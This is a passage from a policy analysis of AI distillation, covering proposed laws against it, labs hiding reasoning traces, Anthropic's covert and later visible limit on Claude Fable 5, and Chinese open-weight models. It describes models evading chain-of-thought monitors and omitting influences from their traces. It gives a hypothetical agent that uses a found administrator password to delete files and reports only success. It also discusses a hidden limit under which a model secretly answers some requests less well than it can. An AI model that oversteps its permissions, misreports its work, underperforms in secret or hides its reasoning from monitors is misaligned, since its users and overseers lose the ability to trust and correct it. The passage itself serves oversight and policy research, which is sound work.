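American courts could enforce a property right in model outputs most easily against American companies. The right would have much less effect on a copier that sells outside the United States or gives its weights away. Fedasiuk argues that a ban on distillation is not technically enforceable, since any customer can turn answers into training data, and that making models impossible to distil would shelter two or three labs from competition. Ownership would also be hard to apply to ordinary text, because model-written text is all over the web and a developer that trains on web pages often cannot tell which model wrote a passage, or whether one did.

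The labs are also badly placed to ask for this right, because writers, artists and news organisations are suing them for training on work without permission or payment. A lab that wanted to stop others from training on its model's writing would have to explain why novelists should not be able to stop the lab from training on their novels.

A property right would also strengthen the prize effect, since a leader would keep more of the gains from being first. Rules against fraud would strengthen it less, because competitors could still learn from answers they obtained honestly.

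### What to punish, and on what evidence

IAPS makes the strongest case for penalties. The companies that copied Claude presumably knew they were breaking its terms and went ahead because getting caught had so few consequences. Resellers earn more by selling more access, and no single lab can shut down the reseller market. If labs only improve detection, they will keep closing accounts and new ones will keep replacing them. IAPS wants the government to consider Entity List designations and sanctions, along with a NIST framework of minimum defences for smaller companies. It accepts that experts disagree about how much distillation helps, but thinks the potential harm justifies acting before they agree.

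But a penalty deters a lab only if the lab expects to lose more from it than it gains from copying. A Chinese lab that already cannot buy the best American chips and has few American assets loses less from sanctions than a multinational would. Sokhansanj suspects that sanctions would work better as punishment or as a foreign policy tool than as a way to stop distillation. The government has also been slow to use the Entity List against copiers. Resellers may be easier to hurt, since their business consists of buying access to American models, but they are also easier to replace.

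The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, supports passing the Model Theft Act with changes. Maldonado, writing for the center in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, argues that breaking a company's terms of service should not be enough for federal sanctions, because these terms are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. Sanctions should instead require both intentional account fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities. Maldonado also wants a public summary of the evidence behind each entry on the bill's list of attackers, and explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing.

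Maldonado considers distillation from lawfully acquired models quite different from fraud, and also wants Congress to write that difference into law. The request concerns the government itself because the Defense Department wants models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military work. Researchers have found that commercial models refuse up to 98% of some kinds of military query, which adds to the pressure to train the refusals away. The government objects to copying partly because safeguards are lost, so it should also explain what happens to safeguards in its own models.

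Each of these changes could help a determined copier. If the law punished only copying that involved fraud, a developer could avoid it by buying transcripts from a company that had used genuine accounts. A summary of the evidence might show copiers how a lab had caught them, and Anthropic's best evidence against Moonshot was metadata that Moonshot could learn to hide. An exemption for academics could attract laboratories that work with the Chinese military. Careful drafting would fix many of these problems. The summary could leave out methods, and the exemption could apply only to researchers who use their real names and disclose who funds them. Purchased transcripts are harder to address, but Congress could penalise foreign developers that knowingly buy them from fraudulent resellers, much as the law treats people who buy stolen goods, without making the text anybody's property.

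Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, argues that the response should depend on the problem a law is meant to solve. If the problem is illegitimate access, the government should help labs detect false accounts, share information and build computer fraud cases. If it is the spread of dangerous capabilities, the first step should be to find out whether distillation contributes much to it. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could measure whether distillation strengthens dangerous capabilities or strips away safeguards, and whether existing open-weight models would give a copier the same help. Stronger measures could follow if the results justified them.

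The problem with this order is that it takes time. Followers train on each new model within weeks, and nobody can recall an open-weight copy after a study finds it dangerous. Computer fraud charges would do little to people who never leave China. But the case for waiting applies mainly to property rights and to penalties for honest customers. Sokhansanj does not rule out sanctions, and fraud is reason enough for the government to act, whatever CAISI finds. The three positions are closer on fraud than they seem. They differ most over customers who are truthful about their identity but break a contract clause against training.

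### Three users

Even if a foreign lab with thousands of fake accounts, a university group and an American start-up each trained a model on the same answers, the law would treat them very differently.

| User | Existing law | Model Theft Act | Property right in outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign lab with thousands of false accounts | Breach of contract, perhaps computer fraud | Public listing, possible sanctions | Adds a claim that is hard to enforce abroad |
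| University group studying deception | Breach of contract if the terms forbid it | No penalty if American, possible penalty if foreign and in breach | Needs permission unless the law exempts research |
| Domestic start-up using purchased outputs | Breach of contract if it agreed to terms that forbid it | No penalty | Needs permission |

The safety case for rules against fraud is strongest for the foreign lab. They would delay or weaken its next model, though nobody knows by how much, and would interfere with few legitimate users. The benefit would be larger if the law gave priority to campaigns aimed at dangerous skills, as Zhipu's reportedly was. The bill also doesn't currently let a sanctioned lab reduce its penalties by testing its models and adding safeguards. Allowing this would encourage more caution.

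Suppose the university group wants to know whether a small model can learn deception from a larger one. The group asks a frontier model for several thousand misleading answers and trains a small open-weight model on them. It then checks whether the small model misleads people about other subjects and whether existing tests detect the deception. This is useful safety research, and it is also distillation. The group sends its requests in bulk, concentrates them on one skill and times them to a training run, and the bill treats all three as signs of an attack.

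The group would face no sanctions at Stanford, but it could at the University of Toronto if the lab's terms prohibited the training. The president is very unlikely to freeze a Canadian university's assets over a small model, but the university's lawyers might tell the researchers to choose another project. The group could ask for permission, but a lab might be reluctant to approve an experiment that could embarrass it. AI safety would lose in this case, with no benefit to the public. Maldonado's exemption would remove most of the problem with little downside, because the large campaigns depended on hidden identities and this group has no need to hide.

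A domestic start-up might buy answers from a frontier model and use them to train a cheaper model that handles customer complaints. If it bought them directly from the lab and agreed not to use them this way, the lab can close its account or sue. If it bought a finished set of answers from another company, the lab may have no claim against it. A property right in the answers would give the lab a claim, so it could charge a fee or refuse permission. The lab would benefit, and the start-up's customers would probably pay more. It is hard to see what risk this would reduce, since learning from a frontier model doesn't make a model that handles customer complaints more dangerous.

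The answer would change if the start-up were copying hacking skills and planned to publish the weights. But the danger would then come from the skills and the missing safeguards, and a licence from the lab would change neither. A rule requiring developers to test for such skills before release would apply to both the start-up, however it trained its model, and the lab that sold it the answers.

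## Hiding models' reasoning from customers

Labs can make their models' output less useful to copiers without waiting for Congress, by hiding the reasoning trace and giving customers only the answer, perhaps with a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic already did this before autumn 2026, when both announced stronger measures against customers who try to extract the hidden text. These measures probably slow copying, but they also prevent customers and independent researchers from reading one of the best records of what a model is doing.

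### What a trace is worth to a copier

Suppose a customer asks a model why a program keeps crashing, and the model replies with a one-line fix. A student model trained on that reply learns the fix but not how to find it. The original model's reasoning trace, which may run to thousands of tokens, shows which causes it considered, what it tried, what failed and why it changed course. Answers alone rarely contain such examples of noticing a mistake and recovering from it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* adds that extracting a trace can reveal information the model withheld from its final answer.

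Both labs have compared students trained on full traces with students trained on summaries. The Chinese journalist 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic trained students on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs in real software. The student trained on full traces scored 80.4%, and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

OpenAI's experiment bears more directly on safety because it measured hacking skills. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the experiment. A model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's strongest, did programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a weaker model on the full reasoning traces from those tasks and another copy on summaries of the traces. Both copies then received a little reinforcement learning, in which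 a model practises tasks and gets a reward for correct results. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browser components, and SEC-bench Pro is another security test.

| Test | Stage | Reasoning allowed | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 tokens | 13.9% | 20.3% |
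| ExploitBench | After | About 520,000 tokens | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 tokens | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | About 520,000 tokens | 30.6% | 38.4% |

When both students could reason at length, the one trained on full traces was better at hacking than the one trained on summaries, even though the teacher had been doing defensive work. When their reasoning was tightly limited, the student trained on summaries did better, perhaps because it had learned to reason more briefly.

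Summaries are still useful to a copier. On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning raised the score of the student trained on summaries from 1.5% to 30.6%, well above what full traces achieved without it. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that look effective right after distillation fail once the copier trains its model further. OpenAI added only light reinforcement learning, so its experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage of full traces would remain after a longer training run. A well-funded follower may lose less from hidden reasoning than these scores suggest.

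### What Anthropic changed

When another company's software uses Claude, it receives Claude's reasoning as an encrypted block. The software can't read the block but sends it back with each new message so that Claude can refer to its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, announced better protection for this reasoning.

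The main change ties each block to the conversation that produced it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains that the system now checks whether the earlier messages, instructions and tools are unchanged. If they have changed, it returns an error unless the developer has chosen to continue without the old reasoning. For Claude Opus 5.5 and several other models, the rule applies only to accounts opened since 31 August, where Anthropic saw the most abuse. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to every account. On some models, a block also works only in the account that created it and in linked accounts. This limit also protects privacy, because a leaked transcript no longer exposes the reasoning.

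Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to detect and block extraction attempts. 许 reports that it wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of the time. Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged for requests blocked by safeguards this accurate, which makes repeated attempts more expensive. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack.

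Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these methods have cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract by around 90 to 99%, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). But Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects, so the true fall would be smaller if some copiers found a way to avoid notice. Even after a 90% cut, a campaign the size of Alibaba's would yield the reasoning from about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as Anthropic reported in February for three developers together.

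### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes similar defences. The company trains its models to decline requests for their hidden reasoning while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. Classifiers check what customers send and what the model returns, including anything it passes to outside tools. OpenAI also ties reasoning to an unaltered conversation and stops older models with weaker protection from reading the reasoning of newer ones.

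These measures deal with single requests, but OpenAI's investigators also look for groups of accounts that work together. According to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026), the investigators act against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and OpenAI shares what it learns about the attackers with other labs.

OpenAI tested the defences by having six AI models try to extract the hidden reasoning. The attacking models had access only to what an outside customer could see, and could change tactics during the attack. They extracted reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, their success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

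A copier will use whatever works best, so the relevant comparison is between the highest rate before and the highest rate after. That rate fell from 54.0% to 0.9%, so a copier would now need about sixty times as many attempts to collect the same number of traces, and could lose an account with each attempt. However, these are OpenAI's own tests, and both the model and the safeguards changed between the two measurements, so the results don't show which change lowered the rate. They also don't show how well the defences would hold up against skilled people who had months to work on them.

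How much these defences slow followers depends on other developers. Anthropic says Zhipu turned to other models when Fable's safeguards hindered it, and a copier that can't get one lab's reasoning can do the same. This is why Anthropic wants every developer and reseller to adopt such defences. Commercial incentives don't help much, since distillers are paying customers. According to 许, Anthropic says it has given up "meaningful revenue" from trillions of tokens by turning them away. A smaller company might hesitate to do that.

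### The burden on honest users

Many companies' software edits earlier parts of a conversation, for instance to shorten it, and they must now change that software or lose the model's earlier reasoning. If the reasoning is lost, the model has to work things out again, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse. Both labs offer tools for shortening a conversation safely, so for most developers this is an inconvenience.

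A false-positive rate below 0.1% can still matter for agents because they make many requests. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and mistakes fell at random, an agent that made 200 requests during a long task would have about an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block. In practice, mistakes probably cluster on requests that look like extraction, so people who study how models reason would notice them much more often than ordinary customers, who rarely would. OpenAI's report gives no false-positive rate, as 日本時事新聞 points out, so outsiders can't make even this rough calculation for its models.

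OpenAI's new usage policy, which took effect on the day of the report, forbids attempts to extract protected reasoning. Without OpenAI's permission, a researcher who tried to extract it to check whether a summary left out something important would break the policy as clearly as someone trying to copy the model.

### What customers and researchers can't see

Researchers usually call a reasoning trace a chain of thought, and they call it monitorable if a person or another model can use it to tell whether the model is doing something dangerous. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why monitoring often works. Models that cheat in training, manipulate data or follow malicious instructions planted in a document often write in the trace that they are doing so. They do this partly because hard tasks require them to write out their reasoning, and partly because they tend to write it out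 even when they don't have to, though that tendency could disappear.

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to free up space on its servers. The agent lacks permission to delete some of the files, so it uses an administrator's password that it finds in an old message. In its final answer, the agent reports that it has freed the space. The company's logs show an administrator deleting files, which looks normal. The agent's trace shows where it found the password, and does so before the agent deletes anything.

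In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) objects to this loss, arguing that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them. In his view, the trace is often the first sign that an agent has gone wrong, and without it a bad process can run longer before anyone notices. His criticism applies more to the original decision to hide reasoning than to the new defences, because OpenAI's customers had summaries before November and still have them. The defences mainly removed unauthorised access, which no careful company would have relied on for monitoring.

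#### How much the visible answer leaves out

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight models on questions that came with a misleading hint, and checked whether the models acknowledged the hint's influence in their reasoning and in their answers. Someone who read only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint. For two of the models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figure was above 90%. The acknowledgment appeared in the answer alone in only 0.5% of cases.

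These results probably overstate what a business customer loses. A customer can tell from an agent's actions that it deleted a file, though not that it followed a misleading hint, and a customer with a summary sees more than the bare answer. The results also come from open-weight models, which outsiders can test this way because the reasoning is visible. They can't repeat the test on Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra, which many more businesses rely on for difficult work.

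Full traces can also omit what influenced a model's answer. In 11.8% of cases in the same experiment, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that a trace can omit important influences even when the model needs written reasoning to do the task. The paper tested only harmless behaviour in models of up to 31 billion parameters.

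Newer models may also be getting better at keeping things out of their reasoning traces. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI found Astra better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes there, which makes some problem behaviour harder to detect. OpenAI also reported that Astra-class models could evade its monitors when testers told them to. The company saw no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and it thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, the most dangerous tasks, which tend to be hard, would remain relatively visible.

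*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) suggests comparing a monitor that reads a model's reasoning traces with one that sees only the model's actions. Preserving traces is worth the effort only if the monitor that reads them does materially better. If that advantage shrinks, because traces get worse or other methods improve, outsiders lose less when a lab hides the traces.

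#### Relying on the lab's own monitoring

Labs can still read the traces they hide. OpenAI describes monitoring them as one of several layers of defence, alongside safety training, behavioural tests and automated review of code. A lab sees traces from many customers, so it can spot patterns that no single customer could.

But it knows less about each customer's business. An agent that emails a list of patients to an outside address may be doing its job or causing a serious breach, and the hospital can tell which far more easily than OpenAI can. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the usefulness of traces and summaries depended substantially on how much of the prompt the reader could see and how capable the reader was. That evaluation concerned whether an answer was correct, but context probably matters at least as much for detecting misbehaviour. The lab also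 has a commercial interest in what its monitors find, and customers cannot check what it chose not to tell them.

One safety argument for hiding reasoning traces is unrelated to copying. If every customer could read the traces, a lab would want them to look polite and sensible and might train the model accordingly. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* also cites work from 2025 showing that training a model against a monitor produces reasoning that evades the monitor. Hidden traces can stay unpolished and informative. This argument is good, but it assumes that labs refrain from such training, which outsiders again have to take on trust.

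### Ways to give some of it back

Labs already use summaries as a remedy. Summaries help customers follow what an agent is doing, and the experiments above suggest that a student model learns less from them than from full traces, at least before long further training. But customers no longer see the evidence directly, and an accurate summary can still be useless to them, for example if it says that the agent "obtained the necessary access" without saying how. Labs could help by testing how often their summaries omit signs of misbehaviour that appear in the full traces, and publishing the results.

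Another approach leaves the trace visible but makes it less useful for training other models. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes the probabilities with which a model picks each token, so that a student model trained on the text learns much less while the original model stays useful. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea and considers whether a copier could detect the changes. This approach seems to harm safety more than it helps. A reader wants the trace because it may reveal what led the model to act, and an altered trace is weaker evidence of that. Hiding the alterations better from copiers also makes it harder for honest readers to know which parts to believe.

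A lab could also warn customers about problems in a model's reasoning without showing them the text. A customer might set rules for its agent, such as never using another person's password. The lab's monitor would read the trace and alert the customer, or stop the agent, when the reasoning suggested that the agent was breaking a rule. The rules would draw on the customer's knowledge of its own business, and the alerts would give a copier almost nothing to train on. The customer would still depend on the lab's monitor, so this would help businesses more than it would help researchers who want to test the monitor.

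Giving vetted researchers full traces would meet that need. A study of whether a model deceives its users might require a few thousand traces, whereas the large distillation campaigns collected millions of exchanges. Even a small number can be dangerous, since about a thousand chemistry answers were enough to strengthen a dangerous skill in the experiments described earlier. But researchers could read the traces and run their tests on the lab's computers without taking copies away, much as RAND proposes for work with model weights. Deciding who does the vetting is harder. A lab that chooses its own examiners can pass over its critics, so an independent body would be a better judge of who qualifies, and the lab could object on security grounds.

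Extending the same access to large customers would be riskier. OpenAI concluded from its experiment that large quantities of traces from legitimate work can teach skills that carry over to other uses. Hackers could also steal the traces from a trusted customer, as they stole training data from the data supplier Mercor. It would be safer to release the trace of a particular run after something has gone wrong, to a customer whose identity the lab has checked. That would help investigate accidents but not prevent them.

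Labs can also publish how well their monitoring works. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that they disclose when reading a model's reasoning traces no longer adds much to monitoring its actions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a simpler early warning, which includes checking whether a person can read and follow the reasoning. These results would not help a rival train a model, so the case for hiding traces does not apply to them.

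## Claude Fable 5's limits on helping build rival models

Hiding reasoning traces makes it harder to train a rival model on what Claude writes. But a rival developer can also use Claude for its own research, for example to write the software that trains its next model. In June 2026 Anthropic tried to limit this kind of help in Claude Fable 5, at first without telling the affected users.

### From a hidden limit to a visible one

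Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which only vetted partners could use. According to the launch post, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would handle requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation. This would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic promised to tell users each time.

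A fourth limit, on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, appeared only in the system card, a 319-page document of test results and safety disclosures. Anthropic's examples were building pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) or infrastructure for training across many machines, and designing AI chips. Fable would still answer these requests, but less well than it could, and the limit would "not be visible to the user", according to the original text quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

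Anthropic named several ways to apply these limits. It could alter the request before the model read it, add a steering vector (a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal signals in a chosen direction), or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small set of weights. The company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, nearly all of it from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

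Researchers found the passage within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported objections from open-source developers who often criticise Anthropic and from safety experts who usually agree with it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that labs use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

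Anthropic backed down within 48 hours and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". On 11 June it revised the system card. Opus now answers flagged requests in Claude's apps, and the user sees a notice. When other companies' software sends such a request, Anthropic blocks it and returns a reason, unless the developer has arranged for another model to take over. Anthropic made the restriction visible but did not remove it, as Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* points out.

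US export controls then interrupted access to Fable 5 for part of June, after someone found a way around its safeguards. The model was back by 1 July with a classifier that blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

### The case for withholding help

In its revised *System Card* (2026), Anthropic says it worries about speeding up AI development as a whole, and especially about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It adds that it is unsure how severe these risks are.

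A model that can do research saves time for any lab that uses it, including a careless follower. In the earlier worked example, this would raise q, the chance that a follower builds the decisive system.

Anthropic's contract already forbids customers to use Claude to develop competing models, much as OpenAI's does. But the distillation campaigns showed that some developers ignore such terms, so the rule mostly slows the more scrupulous ones. Anthropic wanted a technical limit as well because a classifier applies to whoever sends the request. The limit is also narrower than the contract. Anthropic's consumer terms mention training AI models as an example of forbidden competition, and read broadly, they could cover almost any model a customer trains.

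How much these limits improve safety depends on how much Fable speeds up AI research. In June the effect seemed moderate. Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing its research staff, and it found no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress because of AI. The case for the limits has since become stronger. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in early November METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. At 1.9 times the normal speed, a developer would finish a year's research in a little over six months.

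However, the limit takes away only Fable's advantage over the next best tool. On SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real software projects, Fable scored 80%, Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, another coding test, they scored 29.3%, 13.4% and 5.7% respectively. A developer who had to use Opus in June therefore lost a real advantage, at least in the ordinary programming these tests measure. That advantage lasts only until another lab sells a model as good as Fable. OpenAI and Google also have their own strong models for internal research, so the limit probably slows followers and small developers much more than it slows Anthropic's largest competitors. A determined follower might also get around the limit by splitting a project into small tasks that look like everyday programming.

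Mowshowitz considers it legitimate for Anthropic to refuse this help, even if part of the motive is commercial. That seems fair, since companies don't normally have to help their competitors, but it doesn't show that refusing does much for safety.

### Why hiding the limit was worse

In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, Anthropic explained why it hid the limit. Users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it no longer triggers a notice, so the classifier has to catch many variations and takes time to build. With a hidden limit, a user who gets a mediocre answer can't tell whether the safeguard or the model caused it. Anthropic could therefore aim the hidden limit more narrowly, release Fable sooner and wrongly restrict very few people.

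Hiding the limit had a real advantage, but Anthropic had not hidden its limits on hacking and biological weapons, where evasion could do more immediate harm. It had also disclosed the hidden limit in its public system card, where a well-funded rival could read about it and then compare Fable's answers with those of other models. Ordinary customers who never opened the system card were the most likely to miss it.

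Hidden limits also make test results misleading. In Terminal-Bench, one of Anthropic's coding tests, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable scored 84.3%. The system card can explain the gap because the tests recorded each time safeguards interrupted Fable and Opus finished the task, which happened in 20.9% of attempts. If an outside group had tested how well Fable writes training software while the hidden limit was in force, it would have recorded a low score without knowing whether the model was weak, the limit was active or the test was faulty. That score would have been falsely reassuring if the group wanted to know whether Fable could dangerously speed up AI research.

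Research that used Fable only as a tool could go wrong in the same way. A group testing a new method for making models honest might ask Fable to write the training code. If the code were slightly worse than it should be and the training failed, the group might conclude that the method doesn't work. Anthropic had written that Claude would still respond helpfully under the limit, and nothing suggests that the company planned to insert errors. But an answer worse than Fable's best could still waste weeks of a researcher's time.

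The policy also risked hiding one of the dangers on Anthropic's own list. The system card assesses the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. To a customer, underperformance ordered by Anthropic would look much like underperformance caused by misalignment. An engineer who noticed suspiciously poor work might assume that the policy was responsible and not report it. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI".

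Users can't report a mistake they don't know about, so nobody outside Anthropic could check its claim of very few false positives. The company could also have widened the limit later without anyone noticing. As a side effect, early prototypes of the limit made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, in a way that Anthropic thought looked like distress. The company says the version it launched did not increase signs of distress, but customers couldn't check that either.

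Making the limit visible dealt with nearly all of this, though Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Researchers are still better off, because someone who sees the notice can complain, use another model or record the interruption in their results, whereas an unseen failure can end up in a published paper. Lambert had asked why Anthropic did not send AI research requests to a weaker model, as it did with biology requests. Anthropic now does this with the requests it counts as frontier development.

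### Objections to the visible limit

Some safety research requires the same work as building a frontier model. For example, a university group studying how to filter dangerous material out of training data has to build a pretraining pipeline, which is the first of Anthropic's examples of frontier development. A group studying how models work internally may need to train its own models across many machines, which resembles the second. The university's model would be much smaller than a frontier lab's, but the code for the two can look alike, and a classifier may receive only the code.

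Anthropic says its classifiers are narrowly targeted and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. Even if this is true, researchers who study how training shapes a model's behaviour are much more likely than most to trigger them. The estimate of 0.03% of traffic does not show how many of them do, because Anthropic made it for the hidden limit, which it could target more precisely. Goldman reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called Fable's safeguards in general "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would lose help with the AI part of their work.

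A researcher who gets Opus instead of Fable can still do the project, but more slowly. Anthropic's staff use Mythos 5 for safety work, such as translating prompts for safety tests. If models like Fable speed up research, the limit gives safety researchers inside the company an advantage over those outside it, who are better placed to criticise its work.

The limit also fits its stated purpose poorly. Anthropic says it worries about developers with weaker safeguards, but its classifiers assess requests without regard to the customer's safeguards, so a developer more careful than Anthropic would get the same notice as a reckless one. This is because Anthropic can't easily inspect a competitor's precautions, and few competitors would let it. An independent evaluator could inspect them instead, and Anthropic could exempt developers that met a published standard. That would give followers a reason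 to improve their safeguards, which the present limit does not.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic lets itself use its best model for frontier research while restricting others. Goldman quotes him as saying that the frontier will therefore keep advancing while the imbalance of power grows. The objection is strong against Anthropic's argument about the overall pace of AI development, because Anthropic's own research adds to that pace. It is weaker against the worry about careless followers, because if Anthropic is more careful than the developers it holds back, the restriction could make a disaster less likely even though it is self-serving.

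But the restriction could also strengthen the prize effect. If the best model speeds up AI research and only its owner can use it for that, the leader pulls further ahead with each new model, and being first becomes worth more. The effect is probably small now, because other labs sell strong models and customers can switch. If every frontier lab adopted the same limit, the effect would be larger, and a few companies would decide who could do advanced AI research and with what tools.

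### Fable 5.2 and exemptions for safety researchers

Anthropic has loosened its biology safeguards since June, which shows how a broad limit can become more precise. At launch, Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that Fable still does this for subjects with both helpful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology, and promises trusted biologists a way to get full access.

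Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) invites organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity to apply through two verification programmes for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards. An AI safety group that wants help with a pretraining pipeline doesn't obviously qualify for either.

It is also unclear whether the June limit still applies. Anthropic says in its announcement that Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Mowshowitz finds that it differs from Mythos 5.2 mainly in those two areas. Anthropic may have dropped the limit on frontier development or applied it to both versions. Anthropic still protects reasoning traces.

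If the limit is still in force, a verification programme for safety researchers would greatly reduce its drawbacks. Applicants could show who they are, what they want to find out and how much computing power they have. Computing power matters most, because a group with a few dozen chips can't build a frontier model even with Fable's help. The group could still publish a method that a larger developer then uses, but it could do that with Opus too. Anthropic would also have to avoid favouring researchers who agree with it, perhaps by letting an outside body choose among the applicants.

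## Kimi K3 and other open-weight models from fast followers

A researcher who can't get Fable's help with building a model can download an open-weight model instead. Appropriability is lowest for open-weight models, because their developers give away the weights that other labs spend heavily to guard. In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese fast followers. These models are the best available test of whether followers are careless with dangerous capabilities, and of how much control over AI a few companies would have if others couldn't copy them.

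### What Moonshot gave away and what it kept

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights later that month. The White House says Moonshot distilled the model partly from Fable. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was the largest open model so far, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). It uses only 16 of its 896 specialised parts at a time, so it is cheaper to run than its size suggests.

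Moonshot still earns some money from K3, even though the weights are free. Willison (2026) noted that companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. By 27 July, seven providers were offering K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so the free weights had not yet led providers to compete heavily on price. Downloading K3 also doesn't give anyone the staff or computing power to build its successor.

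Moonshot launched that successor, K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and released its weights on 4 November. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, it scored 65.7%, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists it at $10 per million tokens of output, a third less than K3. But it used 150 million tokens on that firm's tests, where the median model used 87 million, so the price per token makes it look cheaper than it is.

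### How far open-weight models trailed in December 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached its score on an index of many tests. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. No open-weight model had overtaken K3.1 Pro by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

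Other measures mostly give a somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found two leading Chinese models four and five months behind on 70 hacking tasks. In its 2025 tests, open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

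Private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can tune a model for questions they have seen. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, placed its GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. On an unpublished software test run by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI put GLM-5.2 well below even the older Opus 4.6. Three months is therefore probably the low end of the true lag, and followers are even further behind the models that labs have not released.

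### Whether the followers are careless

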